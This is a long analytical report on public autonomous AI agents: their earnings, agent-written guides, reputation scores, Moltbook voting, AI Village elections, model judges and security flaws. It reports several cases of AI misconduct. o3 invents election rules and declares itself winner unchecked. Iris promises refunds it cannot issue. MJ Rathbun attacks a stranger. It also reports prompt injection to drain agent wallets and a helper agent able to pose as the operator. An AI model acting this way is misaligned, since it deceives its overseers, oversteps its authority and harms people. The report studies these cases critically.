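- **Level 3:** the agent can also set up copies of itself on other computers, faster than anyone takes them down.
- **Level 4:** the agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code when conditions change.

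To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue E[R] over some period must at least equal its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, rented computing, payment fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose builder reported earning about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a running cost of roughly $1 an hour for the model MiniMax-M2.5, or about $168 a week. The two figures describe different systems, and the $168 may leave out some of the other costs. Still, breaking even looks possible for a cheap agent in a good week.

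The harder problem is receiving and keeping the money. The blog income came through a platform that could have ended it by closing one account. Felix is similarly dependent at a larger scale. Its reported sales may well exceed its costs, but Eliason provided its bank account. An agent has no legal identity of its own, so it is very difficult for it to get an ordinary bank account.

Qu and colleagues see cryptocurrency as the way around this, because whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, with no identity check. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency for model use and computing. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent, TEE_HEE, that could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether and was the sole owner of its X account, so not even its creators had the password. More ordinary services still need a person to set things up. With the agent payment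 system from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the user funds the agent's wallet, for instance with a credit card, and authorizes it to spend.

Platforms are another barrier, since an agent that finds its customers on public sites faces identity checks, CAPTCHAs, login codes that someone must scan with a phone, and bans. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can move to other providers and countries. That may be true of computing, which is much the same wherever an agent rents it, but an audience is harder to move. Reddit's policy and X's selfie checks also both came after the paper, which is dated 16 March 2026.

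Holding its own money also exposes an agent to theft. An attacker can trick the agent into transferring its funds by hiding instructions in a web page or message, a technique called prompt injection. There is little evidence on how an agent would handle such attacks over months of trading, because most benchmarks test one isolated task at a time.

The law currently holds an agent's developers or operators responsible for its acts. Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, like that of a company, so that courts could fine them or order them to carry insurance. They warn that operators could then use the agent as a shield against their own liability. They prefer to let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while still holding responsible the people who enable the agent or benefit from it. Seizing the funds could be difficult because the agent's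 wallets don't rely on a bank that a court could order to freeze them.

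## Books, guides and blogs: how agents publish, and who buys

Most public agents that try to earn money sell something they wrote. A PDF suits an agent with a few accounts and no legal identity because selling one requires no stock, phone calls or signed contract, and a payment link can deliver it at any hour. Nearly all of these PDFs explain how to run an agent. Only one, Felix's *How to Hire an AI*, has a large recorded income, so the case for agents as publishers depends heavily on where that money came from.

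### Writing a book across many sessions

A guide of 66 pages runs to perhaps 20,000 words, which a current model can read in one go. But searches, discarded drafts, error messages and failed layouts also fill the context window. An agent therefore has to divide a book between sessions, like any other long job. A sensible procedure looks like this:

1. The first session writes an outline to a file. It lists what each chapter covers and fixes the terms they all use.
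2. Each later session reads the outline and short summaries of the finished chapters, drafts one chapter in its own file, and marks it as done.
3. A checking session reads the chapters together, removes repetition, and runs every command that the book tells readers to type.
4. A script joins the files and turns them into a PDF.
5. The agent builds a sales page, connects it to a payment service and posts the link.

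Checking is the easiest step to skip, because a tested chapter and an untested one both appear in the outline as "done".

Tally, the agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000, did some of its checking late. According to Running Unattended, it works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and keeps only plain text files between them. Its playbook has 11 short chapters and 14 template files, and Tally corrected it twice on the second day. While writing a public description of its kill switch, a file named STOP, Tally noticed that in the cloud the file works only because the agent chooses to obey it. The playbook also overstated what the file could do. Later that day Tally added a warning to chapter 5 that a dead session can't report its own failure.

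### The guide Felix wrote overnight

On the day Nat Eliason opened Felix's X account, he gave the agent one night to build its first product without help, for him to review in the morning. When Bankless asked whose idea the resulting guide was, Eliason said it was "pretty much all him", meaning Felix, and added that an information product was the most obvious solution. Most other products can't be built in one night without help, so Eliason's instructions largely determined the choice.

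The guide explained what Eliason and Felix had done themselves. Eliason's posts about his OpenClaw setup had drawn hundreds of thousands of views, and the two were already answering emails from people who wanted to know how it worked.

By morning Felix had written 29 pages, built a website and connected most of the payment system. It lacked the right Stripe keys, which Eliason supplied. He approved the launch without reading the guide, and told Mixergy in March that he still hadn't read it. He thinks it made more than $1,000 on the first day.

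One buyer was Andrew Warner, who interviewed Eliason for Mixergy. Warner, who loves Eliason's writing, said the guide was "such a thin piece of work" that Eliason could not have edited it. Other buyers complained on X that it wasn't worth the money. Eliason sent Felix some of the complaints and asked for its opinion. Felix agreed that the guide was shallow, expanded it, and emailed the new version to everyone who had paid. After repeated revisions like this, the guide reached 66 pages. Eliason estimates that Felix agrees with criticism about half the time.

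Free updates are generous and cost Felix almost nothing, but they also made the first customers unpaid editors. The guide's growth from 29 to 66 pages shows that Felix can respond to complaints, but not that it can assess whether the advice is right. Eliason knew the setup well enough to check the guide, but he had chosen to stay out of the text to keep the experiment interesting.

Felix later published about 170 blog posts on replacing particular jobs with an agent, each with a link to hire Felix to build one. It also writes *Claw Mart Daily*, a free newsletter that a subscriber's own agent can fetch each morning and search for ways to improve itself. Eliason told Bankless that he still reviewed Felix's tweets because some were "dumb" and others leaked information.

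### Where Felix's money came from

In an interview with The Next New Thing in March 2026, Felix put its lifetime revenue at $177,417 and divided it as follows:

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Felix Craft (the guide and "personas") | $76,444 | 43% |
| Felix's earnings as a seller on Claw Mart | $80,991 | 46% |
| Claw Mart's own net income | $19,512 | 11% |
| Polylogue, a web app | $470 | 0.3% |

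A persona is a ready-made set of files that gives another agent a role. Claw Mart sells personas and single skills, and charges sellers $20 a month plus 10% of each sale. Felix's own listings there earned more than four times what the marketplace kept.

Even that $19,512 seems to include income from a separate service, in which Felix built and maintained agents for companies at $2,000 each plus $500 a month. Eliason estimated that the service had made about $12,000, which would leave around $7,500 in fees from Claw Mart's sellers. Felix therefore earned most of its money by selling its own files and very little by publishing other people's.

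OpenClaw Report describes the setup service as "where the real money lives", but the service had only about six customers when Eliason began referring new ones to a partner. Felix kept forgetting what clients had asked for and promising work it didn't do. The guide may have succeeded where the service struggled because someone who downloads a PDF rarely needs the seller to remember anything.

The table does not include Felix's large cryptocurrency holdings. As Eliason's posts spread, strangers created tokens based on them and invited him to claim the trading fees. He ignored them for about a week. Then someone launched a token for Felix and assigned the fees to Eliason. Eliason says he gave the agent its X account and million-dollar mission after that launch, though he already had the idea of a business run by an agent.

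For the first few weeks, the crypto was worth far more than the sales. On 22 February, Yang reported $14,718 in product revenue and more than $100,000 in crypto. OpenClaw Report's total for early March was about $195,000, of which $94,973 was in ether. Eliason says he holds none of the Felix token and that a company which makes money only by promoting a coin is not a real business. The March total suggests that Felix was a real business by that standard. Still, anyone holding the token had a financial reason to talk about Felix, which may have helped sell the guide.

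Sales appear to have slowed sharply after March. A newsletter of 20 May, *OpenClaw is an AI beast* (2026), put the total on Eliason's public dashboard at almost $200,000. TrustMRR's *Felix Craft*, a listing last updated on 20 October, gives lifetime revenue of $209,265. This figure probably covers all the products, since it appears in a description of the business beside a reference to its dashboard, but it may be older than the listing's date. If it was current, Felix made about $32,000 in the seven months after the March interview, less than a fifth of what it had made before.

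Active subscriptions on the marketplace, *Claw Mart*, also fell, from 161 on 6 June to 51 on 23 October, according to TrustMRR. OpenClaw Report repeats a widely shared claim that Felix made $300,000 in a month, but product sales alone can't account for that if the October lifetime figure is even roughly right.

Felix's costs were very low at first. Eliason told Bankless that he had spent about $1,500 in all, including the computer. (OpenClaw Report gives roughly the same sum as a *monthly* cost.) That figure excludes his own time, and most of the model use ran on two flat subscriptions totaling $400 a month. Anthropic later stopped covering OpenClaw under its flat plans, according to Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, whose author faced charges of $25 to $50 a day instead. At those rates, a month of heavy use costs $750 to $1,500. Felix could easily have paid that in March,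 but by autumn the same bill might have been a substantial part of its income.

### Guides that sold little or nothing

Other sellers soon copied the formula. *The Complete AI Guide* (Clawdius, 2026) has 117 pages and sells for €29, also under the title *How to Hire an AI*, with a pitch that matches Felix's almost word for word. Clawdius's operator, Diyana Kaidy, reportedly told the agent to build a business and went to sleep. According to the site, Clawdius wrote all 26 chapters in "a single overnight session", which may mean one night of work rather than one context window. AI Operations Playbook uses the $41,000 that Felix's PDF had made by early March in its own advertising. Product Hunt's *Matrix* page presents another agent-run company, with two followers, that sells *How to Hire an AI*.

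Tally's playbook costs $39, and buyers get weekly notes on how the business is doing. At the end of the second day of its 60-day experiment, Tally had 24 visitors, no sign-ups, two followers on Bluesky and no revenue. These early figures don't show how the experiment ended. Tally reported finding another agent that sold similar kits and still had no revenue after about 200 days, which Tally called "the honest risk in my plan".

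A human founder and a small team of agents run the Rogue Agents project, and one of the agents, Morpheus, has the title of CEO. Rogue Agents' *The System Has Agents. So Do We* offers a free 24-page playbook, labels itself as on "Day 1", and lists zero members and zero revenue. It proposes paid tiers from $7 a month to more than $4,999 but does not sell any yet.

Joey, an agent that aims to make $1 million, is a more telling case because it had been working longer. In a DEV Community post on day 48, Joey counted 94 articles, five products for Etsy, seven for Gumroad and no revenue. Etsy had not yet approved Joey's access, and Joey's operator, Ben, still had to activate other parts of the business. "None of these are my fault," Joey wrote. Joey kept writing articles because it could do so without Ben, although more articles could not remove either obstacle.

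Meridian announced its e-book on 10 March, twenty days after the date its website gives for its first start. The announcement is titled *I Wrote an Ebook While Running as an Autonomous AI*, and the book's subject appears only in the text below. Without a sales figure, the e-book is evidence that Meridian can publish but not that anyone wants to buy the book.

### What the AI Village wrote

The AI Village's agents have written things other than guides to agents. In spring 2025, they wrote an interactive story, "Resonance," and performed it at their event in a San Francisco park. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mistook its own misclicks for bugs, later published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

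That autumn, with the chat closed to outsiders, the staff asked the agents to build a following on Substack, a newsletter site. The most successful blog, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week, according to Tekofsky. It had 106 by the time of Tekofsky's report on the year, so most of its growth came while the agents were assigned to attract readers. Tekofsky calls achievements like this almost fully autonomous but notes that the audience was often people who already watched the Village. The agents' merchandise shops, which made about $200 in sales, also benefited from this existing audience.

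The table compares who made the decisions behind these works.

| Work | Who chose the subject | Who approved release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix's guide, $29 | Felix, within Eliason's brief | Eliason, without reading it | About $41,000 by early March |
| Tally's playbook, $39 | Tally, by its own account | No human approval mentioned | $0 by the end of day 2 |
| Rogue Agents' playbook, free | Not stated | Not stated | $0 and no members on "Day 1" |
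| Clawdius's guide, €29 | Apparently Clawdius, told to "build a business" | No human approval mentioned | No sales figure |
| Joey's 12 products | Apparently Joey | Partly Ben, who had yet to activate some accounts | $0 by day 48 |
| Village blogs, on Substack | Staff set the goal; agents wrote the posts | Apparently the agents | 98 subscribers in a week for the best one |
| "Resonance" | The agents | The agents, with people helping in the chat | 23 people at the event |

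### What were the buyers paying for?

Felix's success could suggest that agents can now run a publishing business, but gaps in their work can still affect customers. Agents can certainly produce the material. Felix made a saleable guide in a night, and Joey's twelve products and 94 articles show that output isn't what agents lack. They can also do much of the routine work after a sale. Eliason says that Iris, an agent under Felix, handles 80 to 90% of support emails without help. But when Eliason asked Felix to review Iris's work, he learned that Iris had been promising refunds it had no power to issue. Iris passed them to Felix, which had not been paying them.

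This reading is weakest on demand. If an agent could find customers on its own, some of the other guides should have sold at least modestly, and there is no evidence that they did. The novelty of an AI author doesn't explain the difference by itself, since Tally and Joey offered that too. It may have mattered more in February, when few people had seen an agent sell anything. By the time Clawdius launched its version on 6 March, about a month after Felix, the idea was already less surprising.

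The founder's reach explains the timing much better. Felix made $14,718 in its first three weeks. Bankless published its interview on 4 March, ten days after Yang's podcast appeared, and by then the dashboard showed almost $80,000. Eliason credits the podcast with several "insane sales days". The resulting emails overwhelmed Felix, so Eliason and Felix set up separate agents for support and sales.

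A large following doesn't guarantee sales. TrustMRR's page for *ClawAgora*, a marketplace similar to Claw Mart, shows both a small following and low revenue, with 5 followers on X for its founder and $394 in revenue. But TrustMRR's *LarryBrain* listing shows 51,600 followers for its founder, more than twice as many as Claw Mart's listing shows, and that marketplace had made $36,004 by October. Claw Mart also lost about two thirds of its subscriptions between June and October while its follower count barely moved, from 21,500 to 20,800. New publicity seems to matter more than the size of an existing audience, although three shops are far too few to settle it.

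Some buyers probably wanted the guide's contents. Eliason had spent weeks improving Felix's memory in public, and people asked him why their own agents didn't work as well. The guide gave them his method for $29. In that case they were paying for Eliason's expertise, and Felix was close to a ghostwriter. This would also help explain why copies of the guide did not sell as well, since their buyers had not watched the agents behind them work.

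Eliason's publicity and expertise explain more of the evidence than Felix's skill as a publisher does. A good test would be an agent with an unknown owner selling a book on a subject such as gardening. The closest recorded case is the blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite, which reportedly made about $200 in a week, far less than Felix's income.

### Disclosing that an AI wrote it

These sellers have an incentive to disclose that the author is an AI, because it is part of the pitch, whereas with most writing the worry is that an author will hide the use of AI. Artemis and Oldroyd sell their 59-page guide, *How to Put an AI Agent to Work*, under the line "Written by an AI. For real." Tally's rules forbid it to pretend that a human is behind the business, and its site has a notice that the content is AI-generated. Rogue Agents calls Morpheus "an AI persona" on its sign-up form.

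These labels are welcome, but a seller who profits from presenting an AI as the author has a reason to play down the human's contribution. Artemis's guide credits Jeff Oldroyd using the word "with", which leaves unclear who wrote which parts. Buyers also can't easily distinguish a guide that an agent wrote overnight from one that a person spent a week prompting a chatbot to write. X's labelling rules cover the account that promotes a guide, but not a PDF on the seller's own site.

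Eliason, who has been unusually open about this, says nobody read Felix's guide before it went on sale. He also says that most buyers now give the guide to their own agents, and that Felix has increasingly written it for those agents. If a buyer doesn't read it either, their agent may carry out instructions that another agent wrote and no person has read.

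## How agents rank other agents, and what the scores measure

Anyone who wants to hire an agent or follow its advice needs a way to tell whether it is dependable. Some agents have tried to provide one by building a registry, searching a social network for other agents, voting on one another's posts and electing leaders. Most of the scores they produce measure how visible an agent is, or how openly it calls itself an AI.

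### How AgentFolio calculates a score

AgentFolio, the registry Bob Renze built, has a published formula. In the launch post of 25 February 2026, bobrenze wrote that there was "no good way to verify" whether something that calls itself an AI agent operates autonomously. The code is in the GitHub repository bobrenze-bot/agentfolio. In the README, bobrenze compares the project to Klout, a defunct service that scored people's influence on social media.

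The software collects public data about an agent and gives it up to 100 points in each of six categories:

| Category | Weight | What earns points | Most it can add to the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | Files on a website that describe the agent | 28.6 |
| Code | 1 | GitHub repositories, commits, merged contributions, stars | 13.6 |
| Content | 1 | Published posts, reactions, followers | 14.3 |
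| Social | 1 | X followers, posting frequency, engagement, account age | 14.3 |
| Community | 1 | Skills (add-on files for agents) and contributions to OpenClaw | 14.3 |
| Economic | 1 | A profile, services and completed jobs on the marketplace Toku | 14.3 |

Code adds slightly less than the other single-weight categories because its listed points come to only 95. The final score is a weighted average:

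Score = (2 × identity + code + content + social + community + economic) / 7

The divisor is 7 because the weights add up to 7. In the README's example, an agent has 85 points for identity, 60 for code, 45 for content, 30 for social, 40 for community and 25 for economic. Doubling identity gives 170, so the total is 370, and 370 / 7 = 52.9. That makes it an "Emerging Agent", the tier from 50 to 69. (The README's general formula also multiplies the result by 100, which would give this agent a score of 5,286. The example leaves that step out, so it must be a slip.)

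### What the points reward

Of the 100 identity points, 90 depend on files and where they are hosted. A file called agent-card.json is worth 30 points if it exists, 20 more if its formatting and contents are correct, and another 20 if it is hosted on the domain the agent claims. Two other files are worth 10 points each. The last 10 points are for a detected OpenClaw installation.

According to the README, these files get double weight because an agent that has them is identifying itself as an AI and not pretending to be human. But a person can write the same files in a few minutes, so AgentFolio gives the most weight to the claim it was built to check.

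Someone who puts perfect files on a website and does nothing else scores 180 / 7 = 25.7, or 200 / 7 = 28.6 if they also install OpenClaw. If they then put "AI" in their GitHub bio, they gain 10 code points and reach 210 / 7 = 30, the minimum for the "Probable Agent" tier, without any agent having done anything.

Work that somebody else has to accept counts for less. Merged code, completed jobs, and ratings and earnings on Toku can together add at most 115 / 7 = 16.4 points to the score. Earnings reach their maximum at $5,000, which is worth 0.7 of a final point. Even if AgentFolio counted all of Felix's $177,417, the money would add 0.7 points, half of what an agent gets for having the word "AI" in its bio. Joey, which had earned no money after 48 days, would have reached the maximum for published posts with the first four of its 94 articles.

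The formula also never subtracts points, so MJ Rathbun would not have lost any for its rejected code. Its attack on Shambaugh could have earned points as a published post.

The formula also doesn't measure whether a person was steering the agent. An agent whose operator rewrites every post gets the same score as one that nobody supervises, yet the README describes the top tier as "fully autonomous". The application process doesn't establish autonomy either. According to the project's skill file, by bobrenze, an applicant sends a screenshot of its statistics, a link to its work and its own description of what makes it autonomous.

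At launch, an agent called Eudaemon led the 27 entries with 55 points, and Bob placed itself third with 50. One criticism in a machine-written review on the launch post's page was that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had the same score as Bob. The tie fits poorly with bobrenze's description of the registry as being for entities that "operate independently", as opposed to tools. The README's sample table gives Bob 42 points and labels it "Emerging", although 42 is in the tier below.

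Bob disclosed its own place in the ranking, and there is no sign that it altered its score. The conflict of interest lies more in what Bob chose to count. The economic category relies on Toku, so an agent with many customers elsewhere could score close to zero. Bob's crew was selling its own services on Toku, so Bob could have gained from this choice without intending to.

The README also lists other weaknesses. X charges at least $100 a month for the data that the social category needs, so AgentFolio estimates some of those scores. AgentFolio has no automatic access to Moltbook or Discord, and nobody reviews the quality of an agent's writing. The README's stated principle is "transparency over accuracy", and AgentFolio deserves credit for the transparency. Readers can see most of the faults above only because Bob published the point tables.

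### Searching for agents by how they write

*I Built a Scanner to Find Autonomous AI Agents on Bluesky* describes a way to find agents that are missing from registries. 0coCeo, the agent that wrote it, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and says it operates a company from a terminal. On its fourth day, it searched Bluesky for 15 phrases that agents tend to use, such as "my operator", "MEMORY.md" and "session continuity".

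The search produced 153 accounts, and the scanner scored 57 of them. An account got 25 points for saying that it was an AI, 15 for technical terms in its bio, and 10 each for "session", "memory" and "context" in recent posts. A low follower count added 5 points, on the theory that it suggests a new, independent account.

Six accounts scored above 30, but 0coCeo counted only draum-bot, which scored 35, as a genuine match. Draum-bot is a Claude system that has five followers and compares its own memory files with the theories of philosophers such as Hume. The false positives included a program that posts the titles of research papers and a fan account that plays "Sydney", the persona of an early Bing chatbot.

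A third account on the false-positive list scored 45, ten points more than the match. 0coCeo accepted that it was an AI account but excluded it because it posted mainly about politics. A "genuine match" therefore meant an agent with interests like 0coCeo's, so one in 57 is a poor estimate of the share of accounts that were agents. The scanner's code is in a folder named "audience-finder", and 0coCeo replied to draum-bot after the scanner found it. The scanner worked once as a way to meet similar agents, but as a test of autonomy it has the same weakness as AgentFolio's identity files. It detects only agents that describe themselves in the expected words, a limit 0coCeo acknowledges.

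The AI Village's agents began a more careful search on 11 November 2026, a census of the world's AI agents. According to the memory file on AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* page, each entry needs a stable public page, a statement by the agent itself that it is an AI, and dated public activity since 1 November. The agent that reviews an entry must not be the one that found it. By 20 November the census had published 2,101 entries and held back 147. The activity rule removes abandoned accounts, and the separate reviewer is a check that neither Bob nor 0coCeo had. But the census still relies on each agent's own statement that it is an AI, and it doesn't measure how well the agents work.

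### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook copies Reddit's system, in which users vote posts up or down and authors collect the votes as "karma". In the site's early weeks, an account called SelfOrigin published a post that predicted it would get a lot of upvotes and reach first place, and apologised in advance for tricking the agents that voted for it. The post received 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes, according to Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*.

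Spinner and Illingworth think it worked because agents respond to confident, direct claims. They may be partly right, but the number itself is doubtful. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days, and the highest count on any post was 7,858. Some Moltbook posts described a flaw in the voting system that lets a script cast extra votes by sending requests at almost the same moment. The Decoder reports a different fault, in which a new vote cancels earlier upvotes. Either could explain the gap between the two figures, but nobody seems to have established whether either did.

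Even an honest upvote may be a poor measure of a post's quality. Spinner built a bot that summarised discussions on Moltbook, and was disappointed when other agents ignored it. To attract attention to the bot, she let it upvote every post that its summaries mentioned. Those votes recorded that a post had been useful for a summary.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's votes do not indicate quality. Downvotes equaled 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. Post length had almost no correlation with upvotes (r = 0.063). The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points from four posts.

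The result for length is weak evidence, since a long post isn't necessarily a good one. The near absence of downvotes is stronger evidence, because voting can't filter out bad posts if almost nobody downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold. At each heartbeat, agents followed a Moltbook checklist that included commenting. The advice to upvote good posts was outside the checklist, and agents mostly ignored it.

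*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, calling karma a "robust indicator" of trust among agents. It found a moderate correlation between karma and followers (r = 0.43), but in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger sample the correlation was 0.001. Even if the higher figure were right, it would not establish trust, because accounts at the top of the feed tend to gain both votes and followers. According to The Decoder, single posts stayed at the top of Moltbook's "hot" feed for more than 17 days.

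In an analysis by Tunguz, two authors received 44% of all upvotes, and one of them was an administrator of the site. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) identifies clusters of puppet accounts and suggests that a small number of operators ran many agents each, partly to promote cryptocurrency. An operator with fifty agents could cast fifty votes, and people could also post through agent accounts, so a high karma score doesn't show that agents liked a post.

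### Elections in the AI Village

The Village is a better setting for a vote because every voter is a known agent and the transcripts are public, but its elections still went wrong. AI Digest founder Adam Binksmith described the first one in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had named itself "ops lead" and was instructing the other three agents. Visitors to the chat suggested an election, and the agents voted on whether to keep o3 as leader.

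Claude Opus 4 voted for a new leader and Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had technical trouble and missed the deadline. o3 then announced that a missing vote counted as a vote to keep the current leader, citing rules that did not exist. The agents also surveyed people who had attended their event in the park, and o3 declared itself the winner without opening the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that the respondents preferred rotating leadership.

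Binksmith is unsure whether o3 schemed or made up something that sounded businesslike, as it often did. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, found the unread survey too suspicious to dismiss as a mistake. Both false statements favoured o3, which is some evidence for Labenz's view, but two incidents are few for a model that made things up so often. Either way, o3 was counting the votes in an election where it was a candidate, and only the survey result was independently checked.

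By January 2026 the group was larger, and the staff asked it to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a summary written by a Claude model, GPT-5 prepared an online ballot that never went live. The agents voted in the chat instead and could approve more than one candidate. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine approvals each. DeepSeek won the runoff by seven votes to one. Four days later it won another election 9–0 against Gemini, which also voted for DeepSeek.

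Nine agents had just backed DeepSeek unanimously when it chose to build a knowledge base. It finished the archive but couldn't get it off its own computer. DeepSeek could work only with text, so it couldn't use the Google Drive page to upload the file, and the chat cut off its attempt to post the contents in pieces. The vote may have reflected how well DeepSeek had led so far, but it didn't reflect the text-only limitation that mattered the same day.

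Agreement and results also differ in the Village's everyday work. AI Digest's *o3* page counts 192 requests that o3 made to other agents. The others agreed to 96% and carried out 71%. When Kimi K2.6 made requests, others agreed to 85% and carried out 80%. The two worked with different colleagues in different months, so the comparison is loose. Still, o3 would rank above Kimi on how often others agreed to its requests and below it on how often they carried them out.

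### When models judge models

An alternative to counting votes or files is to have a language model read and grade each agent's work. Researchers have tested models extensively in this role and found that they tend to favour their own output and that they defer to other models' opinions.

The first is harder to measure than it sounds. If a judge gives its own answers higher marks than a rival's, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mixing up the two. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates them by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" score that stands for the answer's actual quality:

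self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − gold score for the same answer

If a judge gives itself 9 out of 10 and the gold score is also 9, there is no bias, however badly the rivals did. If the gold score is 7, the judge has overrated itself by 2 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar method on medical questions, with a panel of outside judges in place of the gold score. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did. Hiding the models' names did not reduce this bias, and revealing them reduced it by about 8%, so the judges seem to favour a certain kind of answer even without being told which model wrote it. They favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount.

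Self-preference varies widely among judges. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some judges underrated themselves. Because of this variation, a ranking can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score for its own work. It could exclude judges from the same family as the agent under review, but that would be difficult in a group like the Village, where many agents are Claude models.

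When the staff asked for original research in May 2026, four of the Village's agents from different companies, including Kimi K2.6, planned a blind test to study this, according to AI Digest. All four would answer the same 30 prompts, and each would rate all the answers. The design is sensible because each answer would get ratings from three other agents as well as from the one that wrote it.

Using several judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If the second and third copy the first, the panel is still right only 80% of the time, and its unanimous verdicts look more reliable than they are.

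Models copy each other to some extent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models questions they had already answered correctly, then showed them a majority that agreed on a wrong answer, and the models sometimes switched to it. They kept switching at a high rate when the majority had a safety credential, whatever standing the researchers had assigned to the models themselves. A badge like AgentFolio's might have a similar effect on agents that trust it.

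*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers can talk a model out of a right answer more easily than out of a wrong one. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) examined panels of models that review content for safety and found that a social cue can undermine the majority vote when it reaches the whole panel. Because models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, the study included a comparison in which reviewers answered again without seeing their peers' answers.

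The Village's chat election had this weakness because each agent could read the votes already cast. GPT-5's online ballot could have kept votes private until the end if it had worked. Private voting would be an easy improvement for any vote among agents, but it wouldn't help with judges that share the same training and blind spots.

### What a ranking of dependability would need

Researchers already rank agents by testing them. The Open Agent Leaderboard tests the whole agent, including its tools and its recovery from errors, and reports cost as well as quality. Princeton University's *HAL* has run agents more than 26,000 times on nine benchmarks and now also reports consistency, robustness and safety. Both base their scores on how agents perform tasks, so an agent can't raise its score by describing itself well.

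Scores on these tests reflect the scaffold and the grading as well as the agent. HAL's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark with a scaffold that uses Claude Code than with the one they first chose, especially after they corrected grading errors by hand. They now consider that benchmark solved. A ranking should therefore list the model and scaffold tested, and the agent should be retested when either changes. Otherwise an entry for an agent like MJ Rathbun would mix the records of several models.

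A benchmark also covers set tasks over a short period, while customers of a public agent want to know how it handles their own requests over months. To measure that, a ranking needs a list of every job the agent started. AgentFolio counts merged code and completed jobs, so an agent that finishes 10 jobs out of 10 gets the same points as one that finishes 10 out of 200. Somebody other than the agent or its operator should decide whether each job succeeded. For the company agents that Felix maintained, this would have been the clients, who knew when it had forgotten their requests.

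The record must also include human help, because counting it can reverse a ranking. One agent might complete 95 of 100 jobs with its operator stepping in on 40, while another completes 80 of 100 with help on 2. The first has the higher success rate, but it completes at most 60 jobs alone, compared with at least 78 for the second. A customer who gets the operator along with the agent might reasonably prefer the first, but the second is the better choice for someone who plans to leave the agent running unattended.

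Serious failures need a separate entry because they may barely change an average. An agent that handles 999 requests well and publishes an attack on a stranger in the thousandth has a success rate of 99.9%. The Village's transcripts contain much of the information needed for such a ranking. For agents such as Bob and Felix, the operators would have to publish complete logs, including failures, and operators with something to sell have little reason to do so.

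## Security problems that agents found in their own surroundings

When an agent finds a real security flaw, other people can verify it, which isn't possible with most rankings of agents. Several public agents have reported problems in the software they run on or the add-ons they install, and some of those reports led to repairs. But agents have also raised false alarms, and security companies, rather than agents, exposed the worst flaws in OpenClaw and Moltbook.

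The reports differ most in the evidence behind them, which can reach four steps:

1. Claimed: the agent says that it found a flaw.
2. Reproducible: the agent or its operator publishes enough detail for somebody else to test the claim.
3. Confirmed: an independent party tests it and gets the same result.
4. Fixed: the people responsible for the software publish a repair.

A repair is usually the strongest evidence that a reported flaw is real, since maintainers rarely change working code to fix an imaginary one. It is weaker evidence when only the agent's own operator checked the flaw. Many confirmed flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue that lists the affected versions.

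### The faults that Springdrift's agent diagnosed

Springdrift, the system that keeps a permanent record of everything its agent does, ran an agent named Curragh during its 23-day trial. On 15 March 2026, Curragh noticed that the previous day's cycle records were missing, although its diary for that day had survived. It wrote a bug report suggesting that the software had held the records only in temporary memory and lost them at a restart. Brady says this report led directly to a repair. On 28 March, Curragh found cycles still listed as pending, with no tokens used, even though their tool calls had returned data. It concluded that the step that closes a cycle had never finished, and Brady calls the diagnosis exact.

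The most serious finding came on 21 March. Curragh hands some jobs to helper agents, which had a tool for asking the operator questions. Those questions entered Curragh's input as if the operator had typed them, so a helper could have given Curragh orders in the operator's name, including hidden instructions it had picked up from a web page. Curragh described the weakness after noticing odd turns in its conversations. It blamed the gap on "a skill deficiency" in its own judgement, but the repair was a software change that lets helpers report only through the results they return.

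Brady built the system, operated the agent and judged whether its diagnoses were right, so these findings led to repairs without independent confirmation. They are still fairly convincing, because each describes a specific mechanism that a programmer could look for in the code. But they don't show how often Curragh was right, because Brady searched the 494 diary entries for diagnostic keywords, got 98 matches, and picked five episodes as illustrations without auditing the accuracy of the rest.

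### Eudaemon_0's warning about skills

An agent that installs a skill, or add-on file, usually follows the file's instructions using all of its own access. On 30 January 2026, a post on Moltbook called the skill file "an unsigned binary", meaning a program that runs without proof of who wrote it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the post under an anonymous ID. *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (Specter, 2026) attributes it to Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site.

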